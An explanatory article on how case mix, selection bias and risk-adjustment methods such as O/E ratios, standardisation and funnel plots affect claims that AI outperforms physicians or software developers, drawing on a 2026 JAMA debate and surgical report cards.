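# Case Mix and Selection Bias in Claims That AI Outperforms Human Experts

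## What it takes to compare AI with human experts

Claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms human experts normally rest on the gap between how often the system gets cases right and how often the experts do. People have made such claims about diagnosing disease, driving, office work and writing software. The gap measures skill only if everything else that affects a success rate was alike on both sides: how difficult the cases were, which experts took part and under what conditions, and what counted as a success. Surgery had the same problem long before AI did, because a surgeon who accepts very sick patients will have a higher death rate than an equally good surgeon who turns such patients away.

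Most claims that AI outperforms human experts come from medicine, and so do most of their critics. In 2026 the two sides clashed directly over a single essay.

### The dispute of 2026

In mid-August 2026, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who has invested in the company and in OpenAI. The four reviewed literature on AI in medicine published since January 2024 and concluded that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing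 chronic disease.

The trade magazine Medical Economics reviewed the main evidence in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Physicians graded 159 simulated consultations and approved of how Google's AMIE, a system that questions patients, drew out the complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on a subset of 302 did so in 15.9%. In a 2023 randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for people on standard care.

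Emanuel and colleagues angered physicians most by arguing that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, having a human check its work makes the result worse. They cite a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Pairing helped where the people had been better than the AI and hurt where the AI had been better. In one clinical example, which the medical reference service epocrates reported in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 reached 76%. The proposed explanation is that experts distrust advice from algorithms and override it when they shouldn't, and that their own skills fade as they rely on AI. If that is right, keeping a physician in the loop leads to more deaths. The essay forecasts that autonomous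 AI will be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030, but it concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. On this view, a physician's work includes judgment, human connection and responsibility for a patient, so a system could outperform physicians on all five tasks and still not be giving medical care. Whyte also criticized the evidence because some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, as Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*.

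Those six groups are the AMA and the national societies of family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists and surgeons. On 30 September they jointly wrote that calling AI inherently better informed than physicians would "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They named no one, but they were probably prompted by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rather than by the JAMA essay. A day earlier he had said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The groups argued that physicians judge a patient in context, ask questions, and take responsibility for what follows. The dispute is over who makes the decisions, since the groups also wrote that AI has "tremendous potential".

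Individual physicians questioned the data more closely. Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published an exchange with Emanuel and Baker-Butler in which they quote his main concession, that AI will often outperform humans "given a curated set of facts". The doubt is about the word "curated", because a patient in a clinic doesn't know which facts matter and somebody has to find them. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji drew on decades of attempts to measure hospital quality to argue that a better process need not mean a better outcome. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The oncologist Vinay Prasad was more receptive and called the essay's thesis "absolutely possible".

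The claim that AI beats physicians at diagnosis can be tested, unlike the claim that diagnosis is the heart of medicine. Whether the published numbers show that AI does better depends largely on which cases the studies included.

### Case mix, strata and selection

Case mix is the make-up of the cases someone handles, by difficulty, severity and type. A walk-in clinic for sore throats and a trauma centre would have very different death rates even if the same doctors staffed both, because their case mixes differ. A stratum is a group of cases of similar difficulty or risk, such as "easy" or "hard". Comparing two sides stratum by stratum means comparing their results on the easy cases, then separately on the hard ones.

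Selection bias is error that arises when the choice of cases or people to count depends on the result. If a researcher builds a test from cases that journals published because they had baffled the doctors involved, doctors will score badly on it, and their score will be a poor measure of their ordinary work. The comparison will also go wrong if the two sides differ in case mix for reasons unrelated to the result, such as patients living nearer to one hospital than another.

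Risk adjustment is the statistical correction of results for differences in recorded case mix. Surgeons' report cards commonly express the adjusted result as an observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of bad outcomes divided by the number a reference model predicts for the same patients. Risk adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as one surgeon's patients being frailer when nobody noted it.

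### A worked example

In a hypothetical comparison, experts and an AI system each handle 1,000 cases. The experts work in a referral centre and see mostly hard cases, while the AI runs on a public website and receives mostly easy ones.

| | Expert cases | Expert successes | Expert rate | AI cases | AI successes | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 190 | 95% | 900 | 837 | 93% |
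| Hard | 800 | 480 | 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 67% | 1,000 | 887 | 88.7% |

The AI is 2 percentage points worse than the experts on easy cases and 10 points worse on hard ones, but 21.7 points ahead overall. The arithmetic is correct, and a press release that gave only the overall figure would be accurate.

The reversal happens because an overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata, and the weights are the shares of the case mix:

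overall rate = (share of easy cases × rate on easy cases) + (share of hard cases × rate on hard cases)

The experts' overall rate is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67%, and the AI's is 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 50 = 88.7%. If the experts had the AI's case mix and the same skill, their overall rate would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. The easier case mix therefore adds 24.5 points to the AI's lead, and its weaker performance on that mix subtracts 2.8, which leaves the 21.7-point lead in the table.

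If the AI is instead scored on the experts' case mix, it gets 58.6% against their 67%, a gap of 8.4 points rather than 2.8. The size of the gap therefore depends on the mix of cases, but in this example the AI trails whenever both are scored on the same mix.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A difference that holds in every stratum reverses when the strata are combined. A moderate imbalance can cause it. With the success rates in the table, if 20% of the experts' cases are easy, the AI pulls ahead overall once about 40% of its cases are easy. The reversal is possible only when difficulty affects success rates more than skill does, meaning that the AI's rate on easy cases (93% here) must exceed the experts' rate on hard ones (60%).

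The same thing happens in real data. The standard medical example is a 1986 British comparison of kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded more often than removal through a small puncture, both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Yet it succeeded less often overall (78% against 83%), because surgeons had used it mainly for large stones.

Splitting the cases gives the fairer picture in these examples because a case's difficulty and a stone's size are set before treatment. If someone instead labels a case "hard" after watching the AI fail on it, the labels themselves introduce selection bias, and the AI's record on "easy" cases will be close to perfect by construction.

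### The same cases, and representative cases

The obvious remedy is to give both sides exactly the same cases, which researchers call a paired design. Each type of case then has the same weight for both sides, so Simpson's paradox cannot occur. Pairing does not ensure that the cases represent the work the claim is about, though people often treat it as if it did.

A paired test can be fair to both sides and still give the wrong result for the job if its mix of cases differs from the job's. Suppose the AI in the invented example now scores 97% on easy cases, against the experts' 95%, and still scores 50% on hard cases. In a careful paired test on a set that is 90% easy cases, the AI scores 92.3% and the experts 91.5%. But 80% of the cases on the job are hard, and on that mix the AI would score 59.4% and the experts 67%.

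In the o3 comparison in the JAMA essay, the AI diagnosed 60% of 377 cases correctly and the internists 15.9% of 302. A reader who commented under Prasad's essay complained about "two denominators for one study in one sentence", which seems to refer to this comparison. The complaint is fair as a matter of form, but the unequal case sets don't explain the gap. o3 made about 226 correct diagnoses. Even if it got all 75 extra cases right, the assumption least favourable to it, it would still have solved about 151 of the 302 shared cases, or 50%, more than three times the internists' rate.

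The harder objection is that these were complex cases, and an internist presumably sees few like them in an ordinary week. The result is good evidence about diagnosing such cases but much weaker evidence about routine practice, where the difficulty may lie in noticing that one cough out of forty is serious. On routine cases, o3 might do even better, or the internists might match it, since most doctors get those cases right.

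Comparisons also depend on who gathers the information about a case. The same commenter argued that in every study where a model beats physicians, an expert had already assembled and checked the case before the model saw it. In their reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an exception, a study of 461 real patient visits in which the AI questioned patients itself in an online chat. The physicians saw both the patients and the AI's recommendations, and their own treatment recommendations were still worse. This is much closer to real work than a written vignette. But according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, these were virtual urgent care visits, for which people had already decided that their problem could be dealt with through a screen. The result is good evidence about that kind of care, but it doesn't carry over to emergency department cases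 such as Whyte's example of a patient with chest pain.

### Errors that favour the humans

Case mix can also favor the experts. If the column headings in the table were swapped, so that the AI received the 800 hard cases and the experts the 900 easy ones, the experts would look 21.7 points better despite being worse on both kinds of case. This could easily happen wherever staff use an AI system as a last resort for cases they could not solve.

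Test conditions can handicap the AI too. Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that this happened in an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, which critics of AI care often cite. In that study, AI performed substantially worse at diagnosis when laypeople typed in the case than when it received a clinical vignette. But the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms, and one of them reported "the worst headache of my life" as a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler say real patients would not make that mistake when describing their own headaches.

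The objection is a good one, but it also applies to some of their own evidence. The AMIE consultations used patient actors, who don't have the symptoms either. An actor works from a script and may well describe the case more clearly than a frightened patient would. That would help both the AI and the physicians, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Old models are another source of bias against AI. epocrates reports that Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They also object that many researchers tested models without instructions suited to the clinical task. Yet the 92% against 76% result they rely on came from GPT-4, which is also long superseded. Discarding old models when they lose and keeping them when they win looks like selection bias. However, if newer models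 are at least as good as older ones, a win by an old model carries over to its successors, while a loss does not. That justifies using the old wins to judge what AI can do now, provided they were sound, but it does not make the remaining studies a fair sample of the evidence.

### Where a comparison can go wrong

A comparison can pick up errors like these at several points, from the handling of raw results to the moment of publication.

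1. Analysts adjust results for the recorded risk of the cases, and the comparison inherits any fault in the model they use.
2. Readers take whatever gap remains after adjustment for a gap in skill, although one side's cases may have been harder in ways that nobody recorded.
3. Researchers choose the test cases, and may choose ones that are unusually easy, unusually baffling or unusually tidy.
4. Researchers also choose the comparator, meaning the human experts and the conditions they work under. The physicians whom Microsoft's diagnostic system beat roughly four to one had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, as Medical Economics notes.
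5. The AI gives no answer on some cases, its operators keep others away from it, and it hands others to a person. The difficult ones may then vanish from its success rate or end up in the human's.
6. The true outcome comes to light only for cases on which a human decided to act. A doctor who orders no biopsy will not learn from one whether the AI was right to suspect cancer.
7. Someone decides what counts as a success, and someone decides which results to publish.

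## How surgeons' results are adjusted for patient risk

To compare surgeons fairly, analysts estimate how many of each surgeon's patients would have died at an average hospital, then compare that estimate with the actual number of deaths. They arrived at this method after more than a century of argument over hospital death rates.

Florence Nightingale published death rates for the British military hospitals of the Crimean War. Iezzoni's *Risk adjustment for performance measurement* quotes an anonymous critic who by 1864 was calling one comparison involving a London hospital "fallacious". Dehmer's *Public Reporting of Cardiovascular Data* recounts that about fifty years after Nightingale, the American surgeon Ernest Codman called on his own hospital to publish its surgical results. Colleagues attacked the idea and he eventually lost his right to practise there, but his campaign contributed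 to the founding of the American College of Surgeons.

Americans could find out very little about hospitals' results before 1986, according to Normand and Shahian (2007) in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*. That year the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, released death rates for each hospital. It hadn't meant the figures for the public, and they drew heavy criticism. The agency had adjusted for risk using billing records, which can be a poor guide to how ill a patient was. Dehmer cites two studies in which report cards on heart surgery differed substantially depending on whether researchers used billing data or clinical records.

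In 1988 New York State's health commissioner saw large, persistent differences between hospitals in deaths after heart surgery, but could not tell how much of the difference came from some hospitals treating sicker patients. The state set up a clinical registry in 1989 and published risk-adjusted death rates in 1990.

### From risk factors to expected deaths

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes how surgeons' results are adjusted for patient risk. It mainly covers coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blockage near the heart.

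Hospitals record about 40 characteristics of each patient, such as age, diabetes and kidney failure, and the department checks a sample against the medical records. A risk factor has to describe the patient before the operation, because adjusting for bleeding during surgery, for example, would excuse surgeons for bleeding they may have caused.

The analysts then pool every patient in the state and fit a logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes that either happen or don't. It relates the probability of death, p, to the risk factors:

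ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of death. Each x is a risk factor, either a quantity or a 1 or 0 for present or absent, and each b is its weight. Analysts fit the model by finding the weights that make the deaths and survivals in the data most probable. Because the left side is a logarithm, raising x by 1 multiplies the odds by eᵇ. A patient's risk is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum of the right side, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

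New York's model for 2015 is based on 8,356 operations and 130 deaths. Diabetes has a weight of 0.6533, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.92. Heart failure in the two weeks before surgery multiplies them by 2.19, and each year of age past 60 by 1.07. For a 60-year-old of fairly average size (a body surface area of two square metres) with none of the listed conditions, s, the log odds of death, is −6.33, and the risk of death is 0.18%. For a 75-year-old of the same size with diabetes and recent heart failure, s is −3.86 and the risk is 2.1%, nearly twelve times as high.

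The rest is arithmetic:

expected deaths (E) = the sum of p over all of a hospital's patients

observed-to-expected ratio = O / E, where O is the number who died

risk-adjusted rate = (O / E) × the overall death rate

University Hospital in Brooklyn did 36 of these operations in 2015, and six of the patients died, a rate of 16.7%. The 36 patients' predicted risks averaged 2.06%, so E was 0.74. Six divided by 0.74 is about 8.1, and multiplying that by the statewide rate of 1.56% gives a risk-adjusted rate of 12.6%.

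Adjusting for patient risk reversed the order of two hospitals. At Maimonides Medical Center, 3.14% of bypass patients died, compared with 2.11% at Buffalo General. But the Maimonides patients were sicker, with an expected death rate of 2.28% compared with 1.25% at Buffalo General. The adjusted death rates are 2.14% for Maimonides and 2.62% for Buffalo General.

The model is good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, though far from perfect. Its C statistic is 0.83, which means that in 83% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Random guessing would do so in 50% of pairs.

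### Two ways to standardise

The O/E ratio uses indirect standardisation, which applies one set of reference rates to each hospital's own patients. Direct standardisation instead applies each hospital's own rates, stratum by stratum, to one common mix of patients.

The invented comparison of an AI system with human experts, in which the AI led overall only because most of its cases were easy, shows the difference. Direct standardisation applies each side's success rates on easy and hard cases to an even mix of the two:

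experts: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%

AI: 0.5 × 93 + 0.5 × 50 = 71.5%

Counting failures, as surgeons do, makes the indirect method easier. The two sides together failed on 73 of 1,100 easy cases (6.64%) and 370 of 900 hard cases (41.1%), and these pooled rates are the reference.

| | Expected failures, easy | Expected failures, hard | Total expected | Observed | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 13.3 (200 cases) | 328.9 (800 cases) | 342.2 | 330 | 0.96 |
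| AI | 59.7 (900 cases) | 41.1 (100 cases) | 100.8 | 113 | 1.12 |

The experts failed slightly less often than the reference predicts for their cases, and the AI failed 12% more often. Multiplying each ratio of actual to predicted failures by the overall failure rate of 22.15% gives adjusted failure rates of 21.4% for the experts and 24.8% for the AI, a gap of 3.5 points. Direct standardisation to the same pool of 2,000 cases gives 20.75% and 26.35%, a larger gap of 5.6 points. Both methods therefore reverse the AI's misleading lead.

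The O/E ratio makes the AI look better than it is here for two reasons. The AI's cases were mainly easy ones, where it trails the experts by only 2 points. It also handled 900 of the 1,100 easy cases, so the expected failure rate for easy cases is based largely on its own results. If the expected rates are based on the experts' results alone, the AI's expected failures fall to 85 and its O/E rises to 1.33. Readers of an O/E for an AI system should check whose results were used to calculate the expected failures.

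*Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example in which two hospitals perform identically but have different ratios of actual to expected deaths. At each, 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients die, compared with 90% and 10% nationally. The hospital where 40% of patients are high-risk has 44 deaths per 100 patients against 42 expected, a ratio of 1.05. The hospital where 30% are high-risk has 38 deaths against 34 expected, a ratio of 1.12. The second hospital looks worse only because it has a larger share of low-risk patients, whose death rate at both hospitals is above the national rate.

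A risk-adjusted rate therefore compares a provider with an average one treating the same patients. Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, warn against using it to compare two hospitals directly unless their patients are similar enough. They studied 4,393 bypass patients at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those of the other 13 combined to allow a comparison with that group, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different to compare. By the same reasoning, the adjusted figures for Maimonides and Buffalo General are weak evidence about which is better.

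Direct standardisation avoids this problem but needs both sides to have cases in every stratum. In another example from Nicholl and colleagues, a hospital that admits no children is 20% worse than its rival for adults and for the elderly. Direct standardisation with the usual national weights makes it look 20% better, because the missing children count as zero deaths. Rescaling its weights to add up to one makes it look 7% worse. Leaving children out for both hospitals would correctly show that it is 20% worse.

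Gaps like this are normal in real data. With more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics, each of 146 English hospitals had some combinations with no patients. Nicholl and colleagues instead used a regression to predict each patient's risk, sorted patients into 20 risk bands, and standardised directly across the bands. The results were very close to the ordinary O/E ratios, so the flaw in the indirect method made little difference there, probably because English general hospitals treat broadly similar patients. The patients seen by an AI system on a public website and by experts in a referral centre may differ much more.

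### Declaring an outlier

Even a perfectly adjusted rate varies by chance, especially when there are few cases. University Hospital Upstate, also in New York, did 31 bypass operations in 2015, and one patient died. Its adjusted death rate was 4.75%, three times the statewide rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06% to 26.44%. The department calls a hospital an outlier only when the whole interval lies above or below the statewide rate. Of the 38 hospitals that year, only University Hospital in Brooklyn was an outlier, with an interval from 4.60% to 27.43%.

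Many registries now make the same judgement with a funnel plot, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). Each hospital is a dot. Its height shows the adjusted rate or O/E ratio, and its horizontal position shows how many cases it had. A level line marks the overall rate, and two curves around it mark how far luck alone could plausibly move a hospital:

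limits = p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the overall rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for limits that should contain 95% of average hospitals or 3.09 for limits that should contain 99.8%. The limits get closer together as n grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. With New York's overall death rate of 1.56%, the upper 95% limit is 2.7% for a hospital with 474 operations and 5.6% for one with 36. The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few deaths are expected, so registries often use exact distributions instead.

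*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) calls dots outside the 95% limits "alerts" and dots outside the 99.8% limits "alarms". If all 38 New York hospitals were equally good, the 95% limits would still flag about two of them each year, and the 99.8% limits would flag one roughly every thirteen years.

Hospitals' results usually vary more than chance predicts, partly because risk adjustment is imperfect. Statisticians call this overdispersion and often widen the limits for flagging a hospital to allow for it. Whether a hospital is flagged can then depend on the method used. Pavlou and colleagues tried three methods that allow for the extra variation on 41 heart surgery hospitals in England and Wales. Three hospitals were flagged in total, but only one was flagged by all three methods. Among 88 hospitals that open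 blocked arteries with a catheter, seven were flagged in total and two by all three methods. A method that didn't allow for the extra variation flagged several more.

Hospitals inside the funnel may still differ from one another. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, analysed 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over eleven years. They kept only the units and years that fell inside the narrowest 95% limits, about three-quarters of the total. Even so, for two patients with the same recorded risk in two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically 13% higher in the worse unit. That would raise a 12% risk of dying to about 13.3%. Some units stayed near the top of the funnel year after year without triggering an alarm.

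### What adjustment changes in practice

Würdemann, Elfrink and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, tested how much adjustment matters for Dutch hip-fracture patients. Of the 39,374 patients at 64 hospitals, 7.0% died within 30 days. The share of patients aged 80 or over ranged from 26% to 72% between hospitals, and the share with severe illness before the operation from 26% to 83%. Given such differences in case mix, the regression's expected death rates ranged from 3.8% at one hospital to 11.1% at another, so two hospitals giving identical care could have had death rates that differed almost threefold.

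Before adjustment, 17 hospitals lay outside the 95% limits, nine with unusually many deaths and eight with unusually few. After adjustment, 14 did, and only six of those were among the original 17. For deaths within 90 days, 17 hospitals were outliers before adjustment and 13 after, with seven on both lists. If the adjusted results are right, most of the hospitals flagged before adjustment should not have been.

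Chance alone would put about three of the 64 hospitals outside the limits. The results of the other eleven or so could reflect better or worse care, or unrecorded differences between patients. The registry had no data on frailty or on specific illnesses such as cancer and kidney failure, so the adjustment used the general severity grade that anaesthetists assign instead.

In the model, patients diagnosed with osteoporosis had 19% lower odds of dying than patients without it. Würdemann and colleagues doubt that osteoporosis itself lowers the risk. The recorded share of patients with osteoporosis ranged from 0% to 57% across hospitals, and they suspect that hospitals that keep better records also give better care. Patients with no recorded severity grade had almost eleven times the odds of death of the healthiest group. A hospital that often left the grade blank would therefore get a higher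 expected death rate, and a lower O/E, than its patients might justify.

Adjustment made a similar difference in New York. In *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*, Marshall and Mohammed (2007) analysed ten years of the state's bypass results using 99.9% control limits. They found 11 outliers with raw death rates and 10 with adjusted rates, and four appeared in both sets. The two methods agreed better when each hospital was compared with its own earlier years, since a hospital's case mix seldom changes much from year to year. They concluded that raw rates may be enough for a hospital that is monitoring itself. The same could hold for a company tracking its AI system over time, as long as the system keeps getting the same kinds of cases. This does not help a company compare the system with experts who see different cases.

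### Did publishing the results save lives?

Deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York after the reports began. *Use of Report Cards and Outcome Measurements*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, repeats the common view that transparency was probably the reason. The New York State Department of Health also credits the programme, saying that many hospitals traced poor results to particular practices and changed them.

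Others doubt that publication was the cause. According to Dehmer, results improved about as much where hospitals reported them confidentially as where they were published, and publishing added little to the effect of confidential feedback. Some of New York's fall may also have come from surgeons sending high-risk patients out of state.

Later research hasn't settled whether surgical report cards improve results. AHRQ found 13 new studies, none of them randomised and all but one with a moderate or high risk of bias. Studies that followed hospitals before and after they began using report cards often found fewer deaths or complications. In such studies, improvements that were happening everywhere can easily look like effects of the report cards. Studies with stronger designs tended to find no statistically significant benefit, but their margins of error were too wide to rule out a worthwhile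 one.

The most favourable recent evidence for publishing results comes from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which since 2011 has let hospitals choose whether to publish theirs. Dehmer reports that risk-adjusted death rates after bypass surgery were consistently lower at the hospitals that published, and that there was no sign these hospitals avoided risky patients. But no more than 46% of hospitals published in any period, and those that did also performed more operations. Hospitals with good results had more reason to publish, so publishing may not have caused the lower death rates.

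## Why risk-adjusted comparisons still mislead

Risk adjustment is meant to bring an unfair comparison closer to the truth, but researchers can check whether it does only when they already know the truth. Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, using patient records from two large randomised trials, one of drugs for stroke and one of surgery on narrowed neck arteries. Treatment was assigned at random, so the trials' own results were trustworthy. The researchers then ignored the randomisation and compared treated patients from one place or period with untreated patients from another, as someone without a trial would have to do.

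Haphazard differences between the groups were large enough to produce false findings of both benefit and harm. The researchers tried four methods of adjustment, and none removed the bias adequately. On average, results adjusted by logistic regression, the method used for New York's surgical report cards, were further from the trials' results than unadjusted results were.

Adjustment had few patient differences to correct for here, because patients in the trial had all met the same entry criteria. Among the Dutch hip-fracture hospitals, whose patients differed much more, relying on raw rates would probably be worse. Still, the experiment shows that adjustment can do harm. It can fail in at least eight ways, all of which can affect comparisons between AI and people.

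### Severity that nobody recorded

Doctors usually know more about a patient than any database records, as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues point out in *Is More Information Better?*, their study of surgical report cards. New York's risk-adjustment model, for example, raises the predicted odds of death by the same factor for every patient with recorded diabetes, however severe the disease.

Unmeasured differences in severity distort results within a stratum just as case mix distorts an overall rate. Suppose a "hard" stratum mixes fairly hard cases, which the AI and the experts each solve 70% of the time, with very hard cases, which they each solve 40% of the time, and nobody has recorded which are which. If 70% of the AI's cases in the stratum are fairly hard but only 30% of the experts' are, the AI scores 61% and the experts 49%. They are equally skilled, but adjusting for the "hard" label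 won't remove the 12-point gap.

Reading that gap as a difference in skill is the case-mix adjustment fallacy. In *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates …*, Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007) reviewed 36 studies that measured both adjusted death rates and quality of care, covering 51 relationships between the two. Better care went with lower adjusted death rates in 26 of these, though three of the 26 depended on a single unusual hospital. There was no relationship in 16, and better care went with higher adjusted death rates in nine. Studies that adjusted with clinical records were no more likely to link better care to lower death rates than studies that used billing data.

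Twenty-six results went in the expected direction and nine went against it, so adjusted death rates probably carry some information about quality. Some of the studies may also have had too few patients to find a real link, or measured quality badly. For example, datasets rarely record how watchful the nurses are, though this affects the quality of care.

The rates seem to be a poor way to judge a single hospital, though. Pitches and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% of hospitals gave bad care, defined as 25% of their deaths being preventable, compared with 5% elsewhere. Only 35% of the bad hospitals were flagged for high death rates, and only 52% of the flagged hospitals were bad. Among 100 hospitals, this method would flag about seven, three of them wrongly, and miss six or seven of the ten bad ones.

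Risk-adjusted comparisons can mislead partly because avoidable deaths are a small share of all deaths. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), trained reviewers read the records of patients who had died in 34 English hospital trusts and judged 3.6% of the deaths to have been probably avoidable. At that rate, a trust with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths would have a ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) of only about 1.04, and a little unrecorded frailty among its patients could raise the ratio by as much. Comparisons of AI and physicians on patient outcomes have the same problem, since many patients would recover, or fail to, whoever had advised them.

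### Code changes by agents and by people

Public software projects are a good place to look for the same problem, because they now receive changes from both people and AI agents. A contributor proposes a change in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge or reject. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents often worked faster than people, but maintainers accepted their changes less often. The agents' changes were also structurally simpler.

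*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examines 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with about 91% of a set written by people. Developers tended to use the agent for documentation, tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Acceptance rates vary widely by type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on AIDev, reports that maintainers accepted 82.1% of the agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new features, a wider gap than is typical between agents. At those rates, a contributor with 70% documentation and 30% features would have an acceptance rate 6.4 percentage points higher than an equally good contributor with the opposite mix.

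If agents get more of the easy work, adjusting for task type would make their deficit larger. But that conclusion depends on how well task type and size capture difficulty, and one 20-line bug fix may take a minute while another takes three days. Developers choose what to give an agent, and they know things that the dataset lacks, such as whether anyone can reproduce the bug. They may keep the hardest problems for themselves, which makes the agent look better, or give the agent bugs that nobody else could fix, which makes it look worse. Adjusting for lines, files and task type cannot show which of these is happening. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, so these acceptance rates are out of date, but a comparison using today's agents would have the same weakness.

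### One label, two different risks

Even a recorded risk factor can mislead if it means different things in different places. In 2007 the health researcher Jon Nicholl coined the term "constant-risk fallacy" for the assumption that a factor means the same thing and carries the same risk in every group.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives a numerical example. Two hospitals each admit 7,000 patients, spread evenly over seven grades of coexisting illness, and 1,500 patients die in each. The risk of death rises from 2% in the lowest grade to 57% in the highest. The first hospital records the grades correctly, so its expected deaths are also 1,500 and its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 1.00. The second often leaves illnesses off the record, which puts 2,283 of its patients in the lowest grade instead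 of 1,000. Its expected deaths drop to 743 and its O/E rises to 2.02, so adjustment makes it look twice as deadly as the first hospital, even though the raw comparison was fair.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in four real hospitals in the English Midlands, whose published ratios ran from 0.88 to 1.43. Using each patient's predicted risk from the national model, they tested whether the relationship between any risk factor and death differed between hospitals. It did for the index of coexisting illness, probably because the hospitals recorded diagnoses differently, but not for sex or social deprivation. The hospital with the lowest ratio listed the most diagnoses per patient, yet its patients did not look sicker by other measures, such as length of stay. As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses, the discrepancy shrank, and by the third year it was no longer statistically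 significant.

Emergency admission also carried different risks at different hospitals. Some hospitals sent more of their emergency admissions home the same day (the share ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%), and these patients were less likely to die (46 per 1,000, compared with 107 for those who stayed longer). If the two death rates applied everywhere, the difference in same-day share would change a hospital's emergency death rate by only about 6%, far too little to explain ratios as far apart as 0.88 and 1.43.

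Mohammed and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency patients may really have received worse care in some hospitals. The largest discrepancy was at Mid Staffordshire, where in one year the odds of death for emergency patients were about four and a half times what the national model allowed for. In March 2009, the month the paper appeared, the health regulator published a damning report on emergency care there. A high ratio can therefore be partly an artefact of recording and still correctly identify a hospital with poor care.

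In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), the team behind the English ratios, accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but called the paper's example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. Later work partly supports them. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012) found that letting risk factors interact made little difference to how English hospitals compared. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* found that leaving out coexisting illness moved the ratio by more than five points (0.05 in O/E terms) at only 16% of trusts. The fallacy can double a ratio in theory, but in English hospital data it usually seems to move the ratio by a few points.

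Errors could be much larger in comparisons between AI and people, because a machine and a person differ more than two hospitals do. Suppose an analyst compares coding agents with human developers and labels a task "large" if the finished change is long. Each side gets the same 1,000 tasks, 800 small and 200 large. Both fail on 10% of the small ones and 40% of the large ones, or 160 failures each. But the agent writes wordier code, so half of its small tasks are labeled large. The analyst therefore counts 400 small tasks and 600 large ones for the agent, and a model based on the human results predicts 280 failures. The agent's ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E) is 0.57 and the developers' is 1.00, although both failed equally often on the same tasks.

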